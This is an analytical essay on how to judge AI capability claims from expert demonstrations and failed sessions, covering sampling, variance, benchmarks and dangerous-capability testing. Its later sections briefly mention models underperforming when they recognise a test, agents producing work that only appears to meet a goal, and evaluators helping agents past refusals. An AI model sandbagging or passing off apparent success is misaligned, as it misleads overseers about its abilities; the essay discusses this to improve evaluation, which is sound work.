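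The following example uses invented variances of 0.04, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.08, in that order, with one attempt per expert and task. They add up to 0.24, the variance of a success-or-failure score when 40% of attempts succeed. The expert variance of 0.04 gives a standard deviation of 0.2, so an expert one standard deviation above the average would succeed about 60% of the time.

| Design | Sessions | From experts | From tasks | From the other two sources | Standard error |
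|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 10 tasks | 10 | 0.0400 | 0.0090 | 0.0110 | 0.24 |
| 1 expert, 100 tasks | 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.20 |
| 10 experts, 10 tasks | 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0090 | 0.0011 | 0.12 |
| 100 experts, 1 task | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0900 | 0.0011 | 0.30 |

An expert who works through 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error only from 0.24 to 0.20. Adding more tasks can't bring it below 0.20, because the uncertainty from using one expert remains. Repeating each of the ten tasks ten times lowers it only to 0.23. With ten experts on ten tasks, the same 100 sessions bring it down to 0.12. Using a hundred experts on a single task is worst of all, because the result then depends heavily on whether that task was easy.

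An expert working alone would not notice the problem, because they can see only the variance between their own attempts, which is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.20. After 100 tasks they would calculate a standard error of √(0.20/100), or about 0.045, less than a quarter of the true figure.

Giving each expert different tasks can achieve the same precision as crossing with fewer sessions. If ten experts each attempt two tasks, and no task goes to more than one person, the variance is 0.04/10 + 0.20/20 = 0.014. The standard error is again 0.12, with 20 sessions instead of 100. However, with only two tasks each, it is hard to tell a strong expert from one who drew two easy tasks. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator assigns tasks at random. If experts choose their own, the average describes success on the tasks they choose.

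The number of experts needed depends on how much they differ. If the standard deviation between them were five percentage points instead of 20, one expert on 100 tasks would give a standard error of about seven percentage points, and recruiting more people would hardly be worth the effort. The studies in the previous section give some idea of how much programmers differ, but nobody has a good estimate for research mathematicians. Getting one requires testing more than one expert, however many tasks each attempts.

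The evaluator can estimate the four variances from a small crossed pilot, then calculate the standard error for other numbers of experts and tasks. Statisticians call this a decision study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses one to decide whether audits of the brands that language models recommend need more repetitions of each prompt or more models.

Comparing two models usually takes fewer experts than estimating either model's success rate. If the same experts use both models on the same tasks, a strong expert or an easy task raises both scores and most of the effect cancels, but any tendency for certain experts to do better with one of the models remains. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which treats prompting strategies as a sample from a larger set, reflects this difference between comparison and estimation by calculating both a relative and an absolute reliability coefficient. Only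 the absolute one counts every source of variation as error.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the same mistake in 1973, with words instead of experts, and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose researchers want to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and show participants 20 of each. If their statistical test accounts for differences between participants but not between words, a significant result supports a conclusion only about those 40 words. The fallacy is to treat it as a finding about nouns and verbs in general.

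In statistical terms, they treated the words as fixed when they should have treated them as random. A factor is fixed if the study concerns only the cases it includes, and random if those cases stand for a larger set. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both essay tasks and raters as random because they stand for larger sets of tasks and raters. In a demonstration, the expert is fixed if the claim is about what Gowers can do with the model, and random if it is about what mathematicians can do with it.

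Clark proposed a test, minF′, that accounts for variation across both participants and words. Using it can change a conclusion. In an example from Schuurman (2011), an effect of repetition was significant across participants and nearly significant across items, but had a p-value of 0.195 on the combined test.

Schuurman also summarises a reply by Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues, who point out that researchers seldom choose words at random. They match the words across conditions or show every word in every condition, and if they do this carefully, the ordinary test across participants is enough. The reply is persuasive for comparisons, and it is a good reason to have every expert use both models. It doesn't help with estimating a success rate from one person, because there is nothing to match that person with.

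In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's argument to tasks, research sites and anything else researchers mean to generalise over. Jahn explains one of Yarkoni's examples in *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited*. In some experiments, people who had described a criminal they saw on video were later worse at recognising him than people who had done an unrelated task. A large replication confirmed the effect, but all its participants watched the same video. Yarkoni objected that adding participants can't show whether the effect would occur with other videos.

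*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Yarkoni's article with 38 commentaries. Some critics accepted his practical advice but not his reasons for it. They replied that experimenters often want to test a theory's prediction rather than estimate an average over every possible stimulus. A theory can fail such a test on one video, and if it passes, the theory itself gives the reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

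Both positions are reasonable for demonstrations because they concern different claims. Refuting the statement that language models can't produce new mathematics doesn't require a random sample of mathematicians. But the claim that mathematicians can now expect such help is about an average, so Yarkoni's objection fully applies.

### Searching for the best result

Suppose that a fraction q of experts have the skill to get a certain result from a model. A random sample of n experts will include none of them with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

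n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

If 10% of experts have the skill, the formula gives 28.4, so the evaluator needs to sample 29 experts. The evaluator needs 59 if 5% have it, and 299 if 1% have it.

A sample may include a skilled expert who fails during the evaluation. Suppose skilled experts succeed in half of their attempts and the others never do. If 10% of experts are skilled and each expert tries once, 5% will succeed on average, and the evaluator needs 59 experts instead of 29. If each expert can try five times, 30 are enough.

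Looking for skilled people usually takes less effort than sampling at random until some turn up. If recommendations raise the skilled share from 10% to 30%, nine experts are enough. But evaluators have to know which skill to look for. A search based only on academic reputation would have missed Price, so it makes sense to recruit some people for their knowledge of the field and others for their experience with the model.

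The number of experts who tried should appear next to the best result. The best of 59 experts will usually beat the best of 10, even when the two groups are equally skilled. Two models therefore can't be compared by their best results unless similar numbers of people used each.

### How experts come to be in published samples

Published demonstrations do not use randomly chosen experts. The GPT-5 report by Bubeck and colleagues has 14 authors. Seven are affiliated with OpenAI, and the others include a Fields medallist, a physicist at a national laboratory and an immunologist. Of the report's 13 case studies, nine are in mathematics or theoretical computer science, three are in physics and one is in biology. The introduction describes the case studies as internal and external cases in which GPT-5 contributed to scientific progress, so an expert who got nothing from the model would not have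 been included.

Three of the four case studies in the chapter on new results have at least one OpenAI author, but none of the three in the chapter on working in tandem with the model do. The OpenAI authors may be better at using GPT-5, have spent more time on it, or work in fields that suit it. With so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

OpenAI staff also had access to systems that other users did not. Bubeck reports at the end of his step-size experiment that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, derived the optimal bound of 1.75/L from the question alone. An outside mathematician reading this in November 2025 could not have repeated that test.

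None of this makes the results less correct. A sample of insiders and distinguished scientists is quite good for finding the best result, and the report's stated aim is to highlight what is possible. But such a sample is a poor guide to what a typical scientist would have obtained from GPT-5 that autumn.

Giving experts outside the company early access creates similar samples. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating program divides a research project among several agents. They gave it to a few professional mathematicians and present three successes. In one, Marc Lackenby asked about an open problem in group theory. One agent wrote a proof, and another found a flaw in it. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in the rejected proof, realised he knew how to fill the gap, and told the system how.

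Zheng and colleagues say that other users found the system less effective for their work, which is more than most such papers disclose. But readers can't calculate a success rate from this, because three successes would be reported the same way whether four people had used the system or 40. The users themselves expected results to differ from person to person. Lackenby thought the system worked best for someone familiar with the area. Gergely Bérczi, who supplied a note with background, known methods and suggested directions, said that how mathematicians use these models would "make a big difference" between them.

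Enthusiasm affects who takes part even without early access, as METR found when developers declined to work without AI. Payment can also shift the sample, because unpaid participants probably already find the subject interesting, while a generous fee attracts some people who don't. The sample won't be neutral whatever the fee, so evaluators should report what they paid, how many people they invited and how many accepted.

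### Experts who write or grade the questions

Experts can also take part in an evaluation without guiding the model. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians supply questions that they have answered but not published. According to *First Proof* (2026), the aim was to learn what AI systems can do "without an expert in the loop". The first batch didn't fully achieve this, because participants ran their own systems and the organisers couldn't verify how much human help the systems had received. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some of its answers, the company presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment".

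The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves. They recruited 17 mathematicians to contribute ten problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors had to confirm that they would do no paid work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human input.

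Thirty referees, three for each problem, then met at Harvard to judge the 39 solutions. The people who wrote the problems had suggested candidates for referees. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labelled with an animal's name instead of the system's. When a proof contained an error, they had to decide whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without showing them the correction. If so, the proof was judged to need only minor revisions and passed.

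With these precautions, the results are good evidence about unguided systems, but no evidence about what an expert could get by guiding one, because no expert did. Having thirty referees makes the verdicts more dependable, but it doesn't add to the number of experts using the model.

The number of tasks is also small. In the third batch, whose results appeared on 14 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems correctly and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). If the ten problems were a random sample of research questions, seven correct solutions would give an exact 95% interval of 35% to 93% for the success rate. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the second and third batches into one rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

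The problems are not a random sample either. Abouzaid and colleagues tried candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and discarded two after the models' replies or searches led to results already in the literature. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. Stump and colleagues screened less strictly, accepting a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Benchmark builders remove tasks the model can do easily, while an expert giving a demonstration looks for tasks it will do well. Typical research questions probably fall between the two in difficulty, so neither kind of evidence directly gives the model's success rate on them.

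The Leipzig questions also reflect who was invited. The organisers had the idea at a meeting on combinatorics and led the invitations themselves. Contributors received no fee, though the host institute paid for external participants' travel. Of the 100 questions, 36 concern algebraic geometry and 22 algebraic combinatorics, but only one concerns probability theory (a question can count towards several areas). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had answered 91 of the questions in a single run with web search and code execution. This is impressive, but it is stronger evidence about the model's ability in algebra and combinatorics than in mathematics as a whole.

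Experts make mistakes in answer keys. After the workshop, Stump and colleagues removed three questions and corrected the answers to four others. Three of the corrected answers were the ones GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A second expert for each question would probably have caught some of these errors earlier.

*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) reports on a study in which twelve specialists in high-temperature superconductivity wrote 67 questions and scored six systems' replies without knowing which system had produced each one. Google's NotebookLM and a custom-built system scored highest overall. Both drew on a curated collection of 1,726 sources, while the other four searched the open web.

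This design reduces the effect of one grader's taste, but the same twelve specialists also chose the 15 review articles from which the researchers built the collection. Systems that used the collection may have answered better, or they may have described the field more as the panel sees it. In a subject with several competing theories, twelve other specialists might have picked different reviews and given different scores. The scores are also out of date, because they come from systems available in December 2024.

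A study needs a rule for when graders disagree. *RMA* (2026) assigned at least three mathematicians to each First Proof problem. For the first batch, it counts a solution as correct only if all of them judged it correct, and as inconclusive if they were split. Generalizability theory applies to graders as well as to the experts who use the model.

### When one well-chosen case is enough

Researchers who work with case studies hold that a small sample can also support a general claim. Robert Yin, who wrote a standard textbook on the method, distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. Statistical generalisation goes from a sample to a population, while analytic generalisation uses a case to support or undermine a theory. He compares case studies with experiments, which scientists don't usually choose at random.

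In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg recommends looking for a critical case. One of his examples is a clinic that wanted to know whether people who worked with organic solvents suffered brain damage. The clinic chose one workplace that met all the safety regulations rather than sampling many. If workers suffered damage even there, people in less careful workplaces were probably at risk too.

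The same reasoning can work for a demonstration. Suppose someone claims that a model can't produce a new proof unless a specialist guides it. The critical case is one in which a user with little training does almost nothing, and Price's single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro comes close. The proof's main idea held up when specialists examined it, so the claim is false, however many other amateurs failed.

A critical case can also support a positive claim about many users. An evaluator might choose a second-year student in advance, as the person least likely to succeed, and give them eight tasks from a defined set. If the student solves seven, the evaluator can reasonably expect most professors to do well on such tasks too.

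That inference relies on the assumption that people who look better qualified are at least as likely to succeed as others. The equivalent assumption for solvents is very plausible, since cleaner air should not cause more damage, but the assumption is much less certain for language models. Someone who assumed Conitzer was the most favourable user for his own problem would have concluded from his failure that nobody could solve it with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The medical study by Bean and colleagues is another reason for doubt, because the models did better alone than with a human user.

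The timing of the selection also matters. Price became an example after he had succeeded, and many other amateurs could have taken his place. His success still refutes the claim that no amateur can succeed, but it doesn't show how likely the next one is to do so. To support a general expectation, the evaluator has to choose the critical case before seeing the result, have good reason to trust the ordering, and collect enough attempts to rule out luck. Even then, a critical case can't show whether 40% or 70% of experts would succeed.

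### A design for a small budget

The following design needs ten experts and about 30 hours of their time with the model, plus time for grading. It estimates what a typical member of a defined population gets from the model, and with a small addition it can also estimate the best result.

1. Make a list of the population, such as everyone who published a combinatorics paper in the past year. Invite people in random order until ten accept, and record every refusal.
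2. Ask each expert for two questions that they have answered but not published, each with a short written solution. They should not have put these questions to a model that might store them.
3. Give each expert two questions from other contributors, at random. This makes 20 sessions on 20 different tasks, and nobody works on a question whose answer they know.
4. Fix the model version, the app and a limit of 90 minutes per session. Ask experts to save the full transcript.
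5. Run each question three times with a fixed prompt and no guidance.
6. Mix the guided and unguided answers, hide where they came from, and have the question's author and one other expert grade them.

If experts exchange questions, the people who guide the model don't know the answers and so can't steer it towards them, and every answer has a grader who does know. The tasks are not typical of all research, because somebody has already solved them with a fairly short proof, but nobody has removed the ones that models find easy.

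The evaluator calculates each expert's success rate over their two tasks, averages the ten rates, and divides their standard deviation by √10 to get the standard error. Because this calculation uses the differences between experts, it includes uncertainty that can't be estimated from a single expert. With the invented variances above, the standard error would be about 0.12. If the average success rate were 40%, the 95% interval would run from roughly 13% to 67%. That is wide, but it rules out both "hardly any expert can do this" and "nearly every expert can".

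Refusals can cause more error than the small sample. Suppose the evaluator has to invite 25 people to get ten, and those who accept would succeed in 50% of attempts while those who refuse would succeed in only 20%. The study's estimate will be about 50%, but the rate for all 25 is 32%. Asking those who decline how often they use such models would at least show whether the two groups differ.

The evaluator can also look for the best result by inviting two or three people who have often got good results from the model, giving them more time on the questions the others failed to solve, and reporting their results separately.

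An expert with no budget can still improve on working alone by trying four of the 12 problems and giving four each to two colleagues. With the same invented variances, this lowers the standard error from 0.24 to 0.17 without adding sessions. The true improvement will probably be smaller, because colleagues are not a random sample and may use the model in much the same way.

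## Interpreting a session in which the model fails

If O'Donnell had not got a solution from the same model, Conitzer's unsuccessful session would have looked like evidence that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro couldn't solve his problem. Most failed sessions are not followed by a successful one, so a reader has to decide what the failure means without that comparison.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

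One verified success nearly settles an existence claim, such as "the model can solve this with expert guidance". A failed session does little to refute that claim, because the chance of success would have to be negligible for every expert and every budget, and the session tested only one of each. A single failure does refute a reliability claim such as "the model always solves this", which a single success barely supports.

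A model that has an ability can still fail for several reasons. The prompt may discourage it, as Barreto and Price found when they told GPT-5.2 that nobody had solved a problem. The model may stop too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. The tools may not suit the model. The same team dropped GPT-5.3 Codex after a pilot run because it couldn't use their harness effectively.

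Whether the model succeeds can also depend on the person guiding it. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents produced solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. With human guidance, one of them succeeded, and its network carried out multi-step computations that were not in its training data. Finally, an attempt can fail by chance.

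Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and expects a model with the ability to succeed in 30% of attempts. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 41%. Ten independent failures lower it to 3%.

But repeated failures are often not independent. If there is a 20% chance that a fault in the set-up would make every attempt fail, ten failures leave the probability that the model has the capability at 18%, and no number of further attempts with the same set-up can bring it below 17%. Ten more failures in a different set-up, with an independent 20% chance of such a fault, would bring it down to 5%. After a few repetitions, an evaluator learns more by changing the set-up than by running it again.

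Some failures are much more informative than others. If the set-up is sound and a model with the ability would succeed 95% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%. Such a high success rate is more plausible for a routine calculation than for an open problem.

### Checks in order of cost

The following checks make "the model cannot do this" more credible. The cheapest come first, though the order can change with the task.

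1. Read the transcript for an incidental cause, such as a refusal, an unreadable file or a crashed tool.
2. Give the same set-up an easier task of the same kind. Scientists call this a positive control. If the model fails here as well, the set-up may be at fault.
3. Repeat the original task in fresh sessions, with the highest reasoning setting that works. Kirgis and colleagues found that the very highest setting often timed out, so they used the one below it.
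4. Reword the task, and tell the model to continue if it stops early.
5. Add hints one at a time. A failure is more convincing if the model still can't finish after someone has told it the method.
6. Raise the budget until more time or money no longer improves the result.
7. Change the harness, and include the one that the model's developer provides.
8. Ask other people to try, including some with long experience of the model. If only one expert in ten has the necessary skill, this means recruiting 29.

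Someone who has done the first three things on the list can fairly write "I couldn't get the model to do this". Writing "the model can't do this" requires most of the list, and even then the claim applies only to the budgets and tools that somebody tried.

### Two unpublished questions in AI research

Kirgis and colleagues ran several of these checks in one of the more thorough negative studies of 2026. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had written it to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the paper's answer online or recall it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

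The two papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, which they call the Personas paper, investigated whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. David Africa of the UK government's AI Security Institute was among its authors. The other, the TabPFN paper by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, studied models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to build a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model less accurate but not when the change in the data is harmless.

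Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, worked on each question for up to six days. It had $3,000 for running costs, separate credits for experiments, and web access. The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and compiled complete papers. The team intervened to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

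The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the Personas attempt 2 and the TabPFN attempt 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued in its paper that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist.

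Nguyen called this "a huge leap", because a few failed ideas don't show that every idea will fail. The agent's own AI reviewer had made much the same criticism. The agents usually responded to such reviews by adding caveats or claiming less, rather than by trying something new.

The team then gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Again, the experiments were too small and the run contributed nothing new. The one improvement was that the agent found and used data that had changed naturally, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes.

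#### From two cases to "AI agents can't yet"

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who co-wrote the study, titled their public summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They subtitled it "Early evidence from two case studies" and called the findings tentative. The paper's title is a question, and its introduction presents the results as early evidence that current frontier models can't solve open-ended AI research questions that take weeks.

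The headline is much broader than the evidence, since it specifies no model, budget or harness. Neither of the two main runs produced an acceptance, but by the exact method used earlier for repeated runs, that result is compatible with a success rate as high as 84%. There were five runs in total, including two pilots and the one with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they were all on the same two questions.

However, counting acceptances understates the evidence. The papers missed the standard by a wide margin, which would be surprising if the agents usually met it. Kirgis and colleagues give further reasons for their wider conclusion:

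- Similar mistakes appeared in all five runs, with two models and two harnesses.
- The main runs didn't use up their budgets. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts the spending at $1,130 and $1,235. The graders objected to the choice of experiments, not to how few there were.
- The original authors had helped to set the budgets, and the agents had to answer only one question from each paper.
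- An agent with a similar set-up had published the iPhone app described earlier, so such agents could finish a long engineering task.
- Other evaluations found related weaknesses. In one, leading models didn't improve at a complex board game after 30 trials, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned.

Later evidence is consistent with this. In November, Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported on a study of about 900 agents in 35 laboratories. The study found that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

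The most serious objection is that the fault in the OpenClaw harness forced the team to reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in resets. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is weak because it rests on one run for each of two different questions.

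The run in Codex is a better answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why its experiments were so small. The argument that more money wouldn't have helped therefore applies to the Opus runs but not to this one.

The grading also lacked a positive control. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to the question, and were co-authors of the study. They weren't given another researcher's attempt at the same question to grade. Kirgis and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the AI reviewers. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether those reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything. Including a paper by a competent human who hadn't seen the original would test both the graders and the AI reviewers, and could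 also hide which papers came from an agent.

The core team discloses that some of its members had already taken the position that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to be imminent. Before sharing any results, the team surveyed 12 collaborators. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and this didn't happen. Well-informed people can correctly predict that a model will fail and still be wrong about what it can't do.

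The study is evidence against the autonomy claim, but its most important limit for judging an expert's demonstration is that nobody guided the research. When the Personas agent settled on a method after five hours, a researcher watching it could have told it to go back and test the others. The team had told the agents in advance to explore for longer, which didn't work, but a timely correction might have worked better. The results make it likely that Opus 4.8 would fail on most questions of this kind if left alone with that budget, but they don't show how far Africa or Nguyen could have got with the same model.

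### When specialists probe for a dangerous capability

Before a model is released, its developer or a government institute may ask a few specialists to test whether it could help someone cause serious harm. If none of them gets such help, the developer may treat the capability as absent.

Judgements like these matter more as automatic tests become less informative. When a model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can't rule out a more advanced ability. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the company's own report on the model. It says the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", which leaves the company with noisier methods.

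Suppose eight specialists each try for a week and all fail. If 10% of specialists could have succeeded, this would still happen 43% of the time. The risk also depends on how many people might misuse the model. If 1% of them could succeed, a panel of eight with the same success rate would all fail 92% of the time, but at least one of 200 people trying to misuse the model would succeed 87% of the time.

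Specialists probably know more than most people who would misuse a model, so their failure is more reassuring than these figures suggest. But they may have only days with the model, while someone trying to misuse it could spend months, and knowing a field doesn't guarantee skill with the model. A study of novices tests a different risk and needs many participants. Even with 153, the trial by Hong and colleagues could detect only a very large effect.

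The version that specialists use also matters. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the company's strongest model. A failure with a restricted version may show that the restrictions work, but it is poor evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability. Specialists need a version without the restrictions to test the underlying model.

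A model may also fail because it recognises the test and performs below its ability, so a failure does not show that it lacks the capability. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a success does demonstrate the capability, whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

#### The cost of each kind of error

If a developer wrongly concludes that a dangerous capability is absent, it may release the model without adequate safeguards. A release is especially hard to reverse if people can download the model. If the developer wrongly concludes that the capability is present, it delays a useful product or makes the model refuse legitimate requests, but it can usually lift these restrictions later.

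Let q be the probability that the capability is present, and suppose that missing it costs L times as much as an unnecessary precaution. If the precaution works, it is the cheaper choice on average whenever

q > 1/(1 + L).

If missing the capability is nine times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the developer should take the precaution whenever q is above 10%. In the earlier example, ten failures in one set-up left q at 18%, so the developer should take it. Failures in two different set-ups lowered q to 5%, so the developer could go without it. If missing the capability were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%, and the developer should take the precaution even when q is 5%.

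A wrong guess does much less harm when a mathematician is deciding whether to try a model on a problem. They might miss a useful idea by wrongly assuming that the model can't help, or waste an afternoon by wrongly assuming that it can. The same failed session can therefore be enough evidence for a mathematician to give up on the model but not enough for a developer to omit a safeguard.

#### What to do before claiming absence

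Kapoor and colleagues' advice on finding the best a model can do also applies here, including dry runs and a record of every intervention. People may help the agent past refusals as well as technical faults. Evaluators should also tell the agent how they will judge it, so that it doesn't avoid asking for permitted help.

Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline to measure the upper limit of performance, and they added instructions to correct mistakes they had seen in the pilots. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the set-up, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems. They recommend that people with different expectations run such evaluations together. On a safety panel, this would mean including someone who expects the model to succeed and has enough time to try to prove it.

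Somebody can always suggest another prompt, so evaluators can set a stopping rule in advance. They might choose a budget at least as large as a realistic attacker's, and stop only when several different improvements to the set-up have failed to raise the best result. They can then claim that the capability is probably out of reach for someone with those resources, which is usually what the release decision depends on.

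### How long a negative result lasts

Even a careful claim that AI systems can't do something can be out of date within six months. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best frontier system it tested, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

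Buntz also reports that the same model scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. Better software around an existing model can therefore make a negative finding out of date. The March scores are still correct for the systems and harness that the foundation tested, but the broader conclusion no longer holds.

A negative claim should therefore include enough detail for a reader to tell when it no longer applies. For the two main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the record could look like this:

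| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of publication | 10 August 2026 |
| Model and setting | Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning |
| Harness | OpenClaw, with a repair for crashes |
| Budget for each question | Six days and $3,000 in model costs, plus credits for experiments |
| Model costs actually incurred | $1,130 and $1,235 |
| Attempts | One main run on each of two questions, after a pilot on each |
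| Guidance | None specific to either research question |
| Criterion for success | A paper worthy of a leading AI conference, in the judgement of the original authors |
| Best result | 2 out of 6 |
| When to test again | A stronger model or a better harness becomes available |

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers, with newer models and improved harnesses. For a safety decision, the last row should be a commitment to repeat the test before each major release and after any large improvement in the available tools. Each repeat should include the tasks on which the old model came closest to succeeding, since a small improvement may change those results.
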